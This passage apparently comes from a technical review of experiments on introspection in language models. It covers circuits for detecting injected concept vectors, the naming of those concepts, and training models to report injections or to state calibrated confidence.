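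Two interventions show that the gates affect the report:

- The experimenters left the injection in place but restored the gates to the activity they have without one. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. (The study calls this "ablation", although it switches the gates back on.)
- They injected nothing but reduced the gates to the activity they have after an injection. The model then reported a thought on up to 25.1% of trials.

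The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect in the same tests. An injection therefore seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening a default "no". The top gate's response to injections is much weaker in the base model, so this mechanism apparently develops during post-training.

The gates come after a much larger group of features that Macar and colleagues call "evidence carriers". These become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. The carriers number in the hundreds of thousands and are most concentrated at layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates are in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as features for geological terms that respond to "granite" and features for astronomy that respond to "constellations". Others are generic, such as features for emphatic interjections. Different concepts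 activate different carriers but suppress the same gates.

When the experimenters returned all the carriers to their normal activity during an injection, the top gate's activity roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. This is good evidence that the carriers affect that gate. The evidence linking carriers to the model's answer is weaker, because restoring the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. Macar and colleagues infer that many features each contribute a little evidence. This is plausible, but they selected the carriers partly for being connected to the gates in the right way, so the existence of such features does not itself confirm the account.

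The circuit also explains only part of why the model detects some concepts and not others. The top gate tends to be less active for concepts the model detects more often, but the correlation is weak (−0.228).

### Whether something changed and where

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues published *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which avoids two weaknesses of this approach. A transcoder only approximates the model, so its features may not match the model's own computation, and free-form replies need a second model to grade them. Zou and colleagues instead studied the model's attention heads directly and used their ten-position task, in which the only answers are a position's label or "none". The text is the same with and without an injection, and the score depends only on the probabilities of the answer's first token.

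They tested each model with digits, letters and number words as labels, in normal and in shuffled order. The average scores were:

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Choosing a position at random would be right 10% of the time. The averages in the last column include some poor results. With shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of prompts without an injection and named a position on the rest. With shuffled number words, Llama was correct on 26.7% of these prompts and Gemma on 50%. Each figure comes from only 30 prompts, but the failures are too large to be due to chance. The accuracy after an injection covers only favourable cases, because Zou and colleagues had screened the models' English vocabulary and kept the 300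 concepts that each model located best.

Random vectors of the same length almost never led the models to name the right position (0% to 6.7%), and they didn't make the models name positions more often than they did without an injection. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models respond to what is injected and not just to being disturbed. The comparison favours the concept vectors, however, because only they had been selected for success. The result is still evidence against a mechanism that responds to any sufficiently large change.

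Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads with different effects. An automated search selected the "gate heads", a set of 32 middle-layer heads in each model (3% to 4% of its total), for their joint effect on whether the model names a position. After an injection, their output favours naming a position. They are distinct from Gemma's gate features, which promote "no" and become less active after an injection. When the researchers restored the gate heads to their normal output during an injection, the share of "none" answers rose from 24–38% to 61–82%.

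Each model has only one or two "router heads", which are in a later layer and attend to the token immediately after the altered one. The experimenters injected a concept at one position and forced these heads to attend to a different one. Qwen then named the second position on 63% of trials, Llama on 70% and Gemma on 36%. Gemma still named the original position on 28% of trials.

To see how the groups work together, Zou and colleagues started with a run that had no injection. They replaced the output of one or both groups with output recorded during an injection, and counted how often the model named any position:

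| Gate heads | Router heads | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Normal | From an injected run | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| From an injected run | Normal | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| From an injected run | From an injected run | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Information about the location has little effect by itself (second row). The gate heads have a much larger effect, even when there is no altered position for the router heads to find.

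The most informative version combined outputs from injections at different positions. For example, the gate heads' output might come from a run with an injection at position 3 and the router heads' output from a run with one at position 7. The model should then answer "3" if the gate heads determine the location, or "7" if the router heads do. Across all such combinations, the models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3% to 5%. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the other answers were "none". Llama named one of the eight remaining positions about 33% of the time, so the division of labour between the two groups is much less clear in that model.

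Zou and colleagues also asked why the models locate some concepts better than others. A head's response to an injected change depends on the size of the change and on how well it lines up with what the head is looking for. For the largest component of the change in a head's keys, the response is proportional to

$$\sigma_1 \, |v_1 \cdot q|,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the size of the component, $v_1$ its direction and $q$ the head's query. Compared with poorly located concepts, well-located ones had sizes 1.08 to 1.22 times as large, but their match with the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as strong. What the gate heads can read therefore seems to matter more than how much the injection changes.

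The two circuit studies appear to disagree about the role of attention, which hardly mattered in Gemma 3 27B. Differences between their tasks probably explain much of this. Zou and colleagues alter a single earlier token, so attention has to carry the information to where the model answers. In Lindsey's set-up, which Macar and colleagues adapted, the injection also covers the tokens just before the answer, where an MLP can respond to it directly. The studies also inject at different layers. In Llama and Gemma, Zou and colleagues inject at the output of the first layer, which is closer to giving the model a strange input than to changing a representation it has already formed.

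### Which contents a model can name

Naming an injected concept depends on mostly different parts of the model from detecting one. Macar and colleagues measured naming separately by starting Gemma's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so that the model only had to supply the concept. Detection was best when they injected at middle layers, but naming kept improving towards the late ones. Restoring the gates had removed most of the detection, but it reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This separation would explain how a model can report an injection and then name the wrong concept.

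*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) examines what makes a concept available for naming. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the directions behind the rugby experiment, each of which makes the model more likely to say a particular word. These directions come from a tool called the Jacobian lens. It averages the effect of a small change in the activations $h_\ell$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, on the final layer's activations at the same or a later position $t'$:

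$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The second formula is the logit lens with $J_\ell$ added, to correct for what later layers usually do.

Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors made by Lindsey's method and split each into two parts. One was a combination of 16 word directions, and the other was everything left over. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. They then repeated the experiment in which Claude thinks of an item from a category, using each part to replace the item with another. They scaled the changes to the same size and counted how often the new item entered the model's five most likely answers:

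| What they exchanged | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| Single word directions | 88% |
| The part made of word directions | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% |

Even the last 5% seems to depend on the word directions. When the researchers held the relevant directions at their normal values, later layers could not reconstruct the concept there, and the effect disappeared. An injected concept can therefore change most of a model's activation vector in ways that contribute almost nothing to what the model names. The scaling exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since it enlarges the small part almost four times relative to the rest. Some contrast is also to be expected, because the word directions were chosen for their effect on words.

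The same directions also affect reasoning, which is more surprising. Claude normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt or the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps redirected the answers to 70% of 50 similar two-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues compare these contents to a "global workspace", a neuroscience term for a small store of information that many brain processes can use.

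Other abilities bypass this store. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the store. When asked, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when the passage contained a French sentence, even though its reportable label for the passage was now French. Results were similar across eight passages. The anomaly was in the text rather than the activations, but the experiment shows that a model can notice something out of place without relying on the stored contents it would name.

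The study also included an injection test, the one in which Claude reported "lightning". According to the full study, the claim to have detected a thought is already written into Claude's reply, so the test measures naming and not detection. Without an injection, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best passed on word directions between positions reduced how often Claude named the injected concept from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. These heads are evidently important for carrying a concept to the point where the model names it, but the result doesn't show how Claude would notice an injection unprompted.

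### A second-order representation or a sensitive detector

A sensitive detector alone can explain the circuit findings so far. The findings do help answer one objection to introspection experiments, "causal bypassing", which Macar and colleagues attribute to Morris and Plunkett. The objection is that an intervention may produce a correct report by a route that never passes through the state the report describes. A vector for "bread" can lead directly to the word "bread", but it has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. Detecting the injection therefore requires an intermediate step, and the carriers and gates are a good candidate for it.

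Lindsey also requires that this step represent the model's own state. Singh and colleagues had named three signs of such a representation: it should respond to various abnormalities, other processes should use it, and researchers should be able to separate it from its usual trigger. The circuits meet the last condition, since changing the gates made Gemma report a thought when there was none. But this tells us little about what the circuits represent, just as setting off a smoke alarm with its test button tells us little about what the alarm represents. The evidence that the circuits respond to various abnormalities is mixed, because many concepts weaken the same gates in Gemma, but random vectors had no such effect on the smaller models' reports.

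It is less clear whether other processes use the signal. The gates look like general features for negative answers, so a weakened gate may mean only that the model has become less certain of "no". That would also fit the proposal that injections just make a model unsure. Researchers could test this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and measuring the gates' activity. If the gates weakened just as much, they would not be specific to questions about the model's own state, and some other mechanism would have to keep the unrelated answers at "no".

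Zou and colleagues interpret their circuit as metacognitive in a functional sense. Information about the location is not enough to produce a report, so the model does not translate the disturbance directly into a label. Their results support this, but a model would need to make the same two decisions to say which of ten sentences, if any, contains a spelling mistake. If the same gate heads controlled the answer "none" in that task, they would be general-purpose heads for searching a list, and their role in detecting injections would not be evidence of self-monitoring.

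Gurnee and colleagues found the closest thing to a representation of a thought as a thought. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. During the copying, the lens showed "orange" along with "thinking", "imagery" and "focused". The researchers interpret these words as representing both the act of imagining and its content. But the instruction to concentrate could have prompted these words, and the researchers acknowledge that the lens lists active concepts without showing how the model connects them. The lens would show "thinking" and "orange" whether the model represented itself as thinking about an orange or merely had both concepts active.

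Injecting "orange" without any instruction to think about it would remove the first problem. If "thinking" also became active, researchers could suppress it and ask the model whether it detected a thought. A model that relied on a representation of its own thinking should stop saying yes, but should still be able to name "orange" when its reply already contains the claim that it detected a thought.

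## Training experiments: where the abilities come from and how far they can be improved

The gate features behind Gemma 3 27B's default "no" seem to develop during post-training. Researchers test copies of a model saved at different stages of training to find out which stage produces an ability. They also train models to report on their own state, which shows how far the ability can improve and whether it extends beyond the training examples.

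### When detection appears in ordinary training

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma's base model reports an injection about equally often whether or not there is one. It reported one on 42.3% of control trials, which had no injection, and on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at strengths up to 4. The post-trained model detected 38.2% of injections at strength 4 and gave no false positives. Post-training therefore changed the answers on control trials far more than those on injection trials.

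Macar and colleagues tested a copy of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of its training. After pre-training, its developers trained it to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning. The base model and the imitation-trained copy gave many false positives and could not tell injection trials from control trials. The model could first tell them apart after preference training, when the false-positive rate fell to about zero.

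The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt $x$ with a better answer $y_w$ and a worse answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability from the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability from a frozen copy. The function $\sigma$ keeps its output between 0 and 1, as it does in the correctness probes, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model favours the better answer over the worse one more strongly than the frozen copy does. Imitation training only makes the example answers more likely, without comparing them with worse ones.

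To find out whether the comparison itself matters, Macar and colleagues took the imitation-trained OLMo model and gave it further training on 5,000 pairs of answers in several ways. The table shows the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, in percentage points:

| Further training | $H - F$ |
|---|---|
| Preference training | +14.4 |
| Preference training without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
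| Preference training, "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Preference training, "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the better answers | −13.5 |
| Imitation of the better answers, with a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy | −15.6 |
| Imitation of the worse answers | −16.2 |

Training on good answers by imitation left the score negative, and comparing pairs of answers without a consistent preference was not enough either. The topic of the pairs mattered less. The pairs came from a general-purpose dataset, and training on any one topic, such as code, mathematics or safety, gave between +3.8 and +14.9 points.

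Macar and colleagues did not find out why the contrast has this effect. Preference training may give the model a firm default "no", which an injection can then disturb. If injections only make a model unsure, they push its share of "yes" answers towards 50%. A model that usually says yes would then say it less often after an injection, and a model that firmly says no would say it more often. This could explain why OLMo's scores changed from negative to positive, provided that the earlier copies said yes on more than half of the control trials.

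This can't be the whole explanation for Gemma, because for 55 of the 500 concepts its assistant reported an injection on at least 90% of trials, well above that 50% limit. It could still be the whole explanation for OLMo, which detected only about 10% of injections after its official preference training.

Preference training may also account for only a small part of Gemma's ability. When Macar and colleagues applied it to Gemma's base model, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's own assistant. They suggest that Google's post-training includes stages or data they could not reproduce. The OLMo score also depended on $\beta$. It was +14.4 at $\beta$ = 0.1 but −0.3 at $\beta$ = 0.5.

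### Changing the prompt and the speaker

Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of the prompt on Gemma and Qwen3-235B. Both models kept a moderate detection rate without false positives when the prompt offered to let them discuss some other concept instead, and when it claimed that injections were rare and urged caution. Detection also persisted when the prompt penalised any mention of a concept, which is evidence against the idea that models say yes as a pretext for talking about the concept.

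A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. Both models detected fewer injections and gave more false positives when the prompt did not explain the experiment, or when it described an injected thought as a strong association or something on the tip of the tongue.

Gemma's ability to detect injections depended only partly on the assistant's usual role. When the "user" had to detect the injection, or the dialogue had no role labels, Gemma detected fewer injections but still gave no false positives. However, it falsely reported injections when the prompt presented the exchange as a conversation between Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state. In a story like that, an AI noticing a strange thought is a plausible continuation whether or not a concept was injected.

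The prompt includes a trial number. There were no false positives with numbers 1 to 10, but "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples. An experiment that uses only a few trial numbers can therefore miss false positives that a slightly different prompt would produce.

### What learned denials hold back

Preference training may help create the ability to detect injected concepts, but other parts of post-training seem to hide it. When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse, detection at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and named the concept on 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Four other models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, also improved at some settings, and a random change of the same size generally did not help.

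This doesn't necessarily mean the model became more sensitive to injections. If its original false-positive rate was 0.1%, a few hundred control trials could easily have produced no false positives, and its $d'$ was about 1.85 before the change and 1.81 afterwards. A lower threshold for saying yes could then explain the whole improvement. That would still support the view that the ability was already there, because the model would have had the same evidence before the change but reported it less often.

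Another experiment tested whether models' denials of having internal states limit their detection of injected concepts. Macar and colleagues gave five assistants preference training on about 1,000 pairs of answers. In one set, the preferred answer said that the model has something that plays the role of a feeling, though not a human one, and the other answer denied it. Training on this set improved detection in all five models at strength 2, while false positives stayed near zero. Pairs that rewarded emotional language greatly increased false positives, and pairs that rewarded hedging had no effect. The content of the answers therefore mattered more than their tone. The experiment measures how training on these affirmations changes reports of injections, not whether the affirmations are true.

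The forum post *Training models to detect activation steering* makes a similar suggestion about reinforcement learning from human feedback. It reports that an untrained model mostly refused to engage with the question until the steering was very strong.

Macar and colleagues also improved Gemma's reports by adding a single trained vector to the output of one layer's MLP. They trained it on 8,000 examples covering 400 concepts, where the correct answer was either "yes" followed by the concept or just "no". On 100 new concepts, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false positives. The share of injections that the model both detected and named rose by 54.7 points.

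This vector is the same on every trial, so it cannot carry information about whether there was an injection. That information must come from other parts of the model, so the result is good evidence that Gemma already computes something useful for detection. The improved reports may not use the original circuit, however, because with the trained vector in place, the main gate mattered less and features in late layers mattered more. Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly makes the model report more assertively.

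### Training models to report injections

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, went further and fine-tuned whole models for the task. The study's first version, from November 2025, covered only DeepSeek 7B. Training used 40 concepts, each injected only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward while writing its reply. Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and gave false positives on 6.7% of control trials. After training, at the best injection strength, it detected 95% of 20 new concepts and named 85% of them, with no false positives on 60 control trials.

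Seventeen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of about 64% to 95%. Naming also worsened as injections became stronger, falling to 55% at the highest strength, while detection stayed at 95%. Strong injections evidently disrupted the reply, which often became repetitive.

The revised study used 500 training concepts, 121 new ones and seven models. In half of the injection examples, the model had to name the concept it had received. In a quarter, the prompt suggested a different concept from the injected one. The rest contained either a random vector or no injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities. The results on new concepts were:

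| Model | Detection before training | Detection after | Correct name after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave false positives in this test, although Gemma gave them on 4% to 6% of control trials in a separate experiment on the position of the injection. DeepSeek did much worse than in the first version, so its earlier result seems to have depended on the particular concepts, injection strengths or training data.

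The trained Gemma model could usually distinguish the injected concept from concepts in the text. It named the injected concept 89% of the time when the question mentioned a different one, and 70% of the time when earlier text had primed a different one.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested Gemma on vectors made by other methods, all scaled to the same length. The model detected 89% to 96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, with a cosine of about 0.8 or more. It detected 64% at a cosine of 0.70 and at most 9% below 0.3. They conclude that the model learned to detect a particular range of directions rather than anomalies in general. But the training data included random vectors as cases to reject, so the model may have learned to ignore any disturbance that did not resemble a concept vector. Training without those examples would show whether the narrowness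 comes from the model or from the data.

The training also lowered Gemma's accuracy on other tasks, from 73.9% to 51.1% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics problems. Applying 90% of the weight changes kept detection intact but raised these scores only to 58.0% and 33.2%. The Qwen models' accuracy fell less.

Being able to report injections accurately did not help the models resist steering either. In five models, vectors that pushed towards a wrong answer succeeded more often after the training. In Gemma, their success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because strong steering made the untrained models' replies incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

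Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models to find which of ten sentences contained an injection. They trained on concept vectors at varying layers and strengths, and held back 50 concepts for the test. Average accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, rose as follows:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

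Variety in the training data was important. Llama 1B reached only 28.2% when every training injection was at the same layer, and 14.9% when the vectors were random noise. Training did little harm to other abilities, with MMLU scores falling by about two percentage points in the 1B and 8B models.

Hahami and colleagues also report that the skill transferred to a task the model wasn't trained on, choosing the stronger of two injections. Llama 1B's average accuracy on this task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The test cancels out any preference for one position, so the low score before training means that the model tended to choose the weaker injection. Training mostly removed that tendency. The skill did transfer at some settings, since the best result rose from 49.9% to 100%, but the model did not gain a general ability to judge strength.

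### Training models to state accurate confidence

Researchers have also tried to train models to report their uncertainty. An early example is *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022). One way to reward accurate confidence is to penalise the squared distance between the confidence $p$ and the outcome, as the Brier score does. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the expected penalty is

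$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. The model therefore does best by giving its true chance of success. But the penalty does not determine how the model should estimate that chance. It might detect its own uncertainty about the question, or it might learn which topics it usually gets right.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to separate these in ten small open models. Before answering a multiple-choice question, each model had to predict its accuracy, meaning the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. The researchers used a squared-error loss to train both the model and an added probe, which produced the prediction.

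Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the probe's confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test topics. Part of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how strongly a model's answer probabilities $p_i$ favour a single option. For $M$ options,

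$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log M}.$$

Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 either way, but its accuracy is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if it is wrong. A model that estimates its accuracy from its consistency will be confident in both cases.

Qwen3.5-9B did something close to this on medical questions. After training, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions to which it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

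The difference seems to depend on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic topics are similar to one another, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology is quite different from the others. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence also followed consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy on questions that resembled the training data and closer to consistency on those that were less similar.

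Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person metacognition, because it uses a property of the model's own state. They compare tracking accuracy to third-person metacognition, because an outside observer could also learn from examples which topics a model is good at. Consistency tracking appeared earlier in training and transferred to new subjects, while accuracy tracking was mostly limited to questions like those in training. This could also explain why Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK), trained on trivia, was much less informative about mathematics.

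Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network and it could still detect consistency, so it was not simply picking up the final answer probabilities. But a correlation with consistency does not show that the signal is specific to one model. Models may tend to be consistent on the same questions, so confidence could reflect how familiar a question looks. It would be useful to test whether each model's confidence follows its own consistency more closely than other models' consistency.

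This kind of training may do little to reveal mistakes that a model makes consistently, at least on unfamiliar topics. The added weights also left the trained models unable to answer the questions, so they cannot yet serve as assistants that report their confidence. All the questions called for an immediate answer, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

### A new detector or an existing ability

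Fine-tuning on injections could simply install a detector. A probe trained on a model's activations can often recognise an intervention, and fine-tuning may build a similar classifier into the model and connect it to the words "I detect an injected thought". Ferrara found no useful detection in eight models that had not been fine-tuned this way, while his fine-tuned model reached an AUROC near 1 on directions it hadn't been trained on. Success on new concepts doesn't rule out such a classifier, because vectors made by the same method have much in common.

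Fonseca Rivera and Africa argue that fine-tuning redirects a computation that the model already performs. In their trained Gemma model, the changes caused by injecting different concepts gradually turned towards a shared direction, and their cosine with it rose from about 0.2 at the injected layer to 0.75 at the last layer. A matrix multiplication plus a constant could predict the final change from the injected vector. When they added the predicted change at the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as it was after a real one.

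A formula of the same kind worked almost as well in the model before fine-tuning, with a cosine of 0.79 between prediction and result, compared with 0.83 afterwards, so the original model already passed on information about the injection in a regular way. This is weak evidence of an existing ability to monitor, because later layers process any change to their input, and the direction predicted from the original model did not trigger reports in the fine-tuned one.

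Changes that involve no examples of injections are more informative, because they can't teach a model what a concept vector looks like. General preference training gave OLMo some ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one, and weakening refusal greatly increased Gemma 3 27B's detection rate. Gemma therefore has at least part of the ability to detect injections before it is trained for the task. But Llama 1B located injections no better than chance before its training, so a newly learned detector is enough to explain its improvement.

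Gemma's trained vector falls between the two, since it is a tiny change but was trained on thousands of labelled injections. To test whether it relies on the circuit that post-training develops, researchers could train a vector of the same size in Gemma's base model, where the gates respond only weakly. If the new vector worked just as well, the improvement would not depend on that circuit. If it failed, the original vector probably does rely on it.
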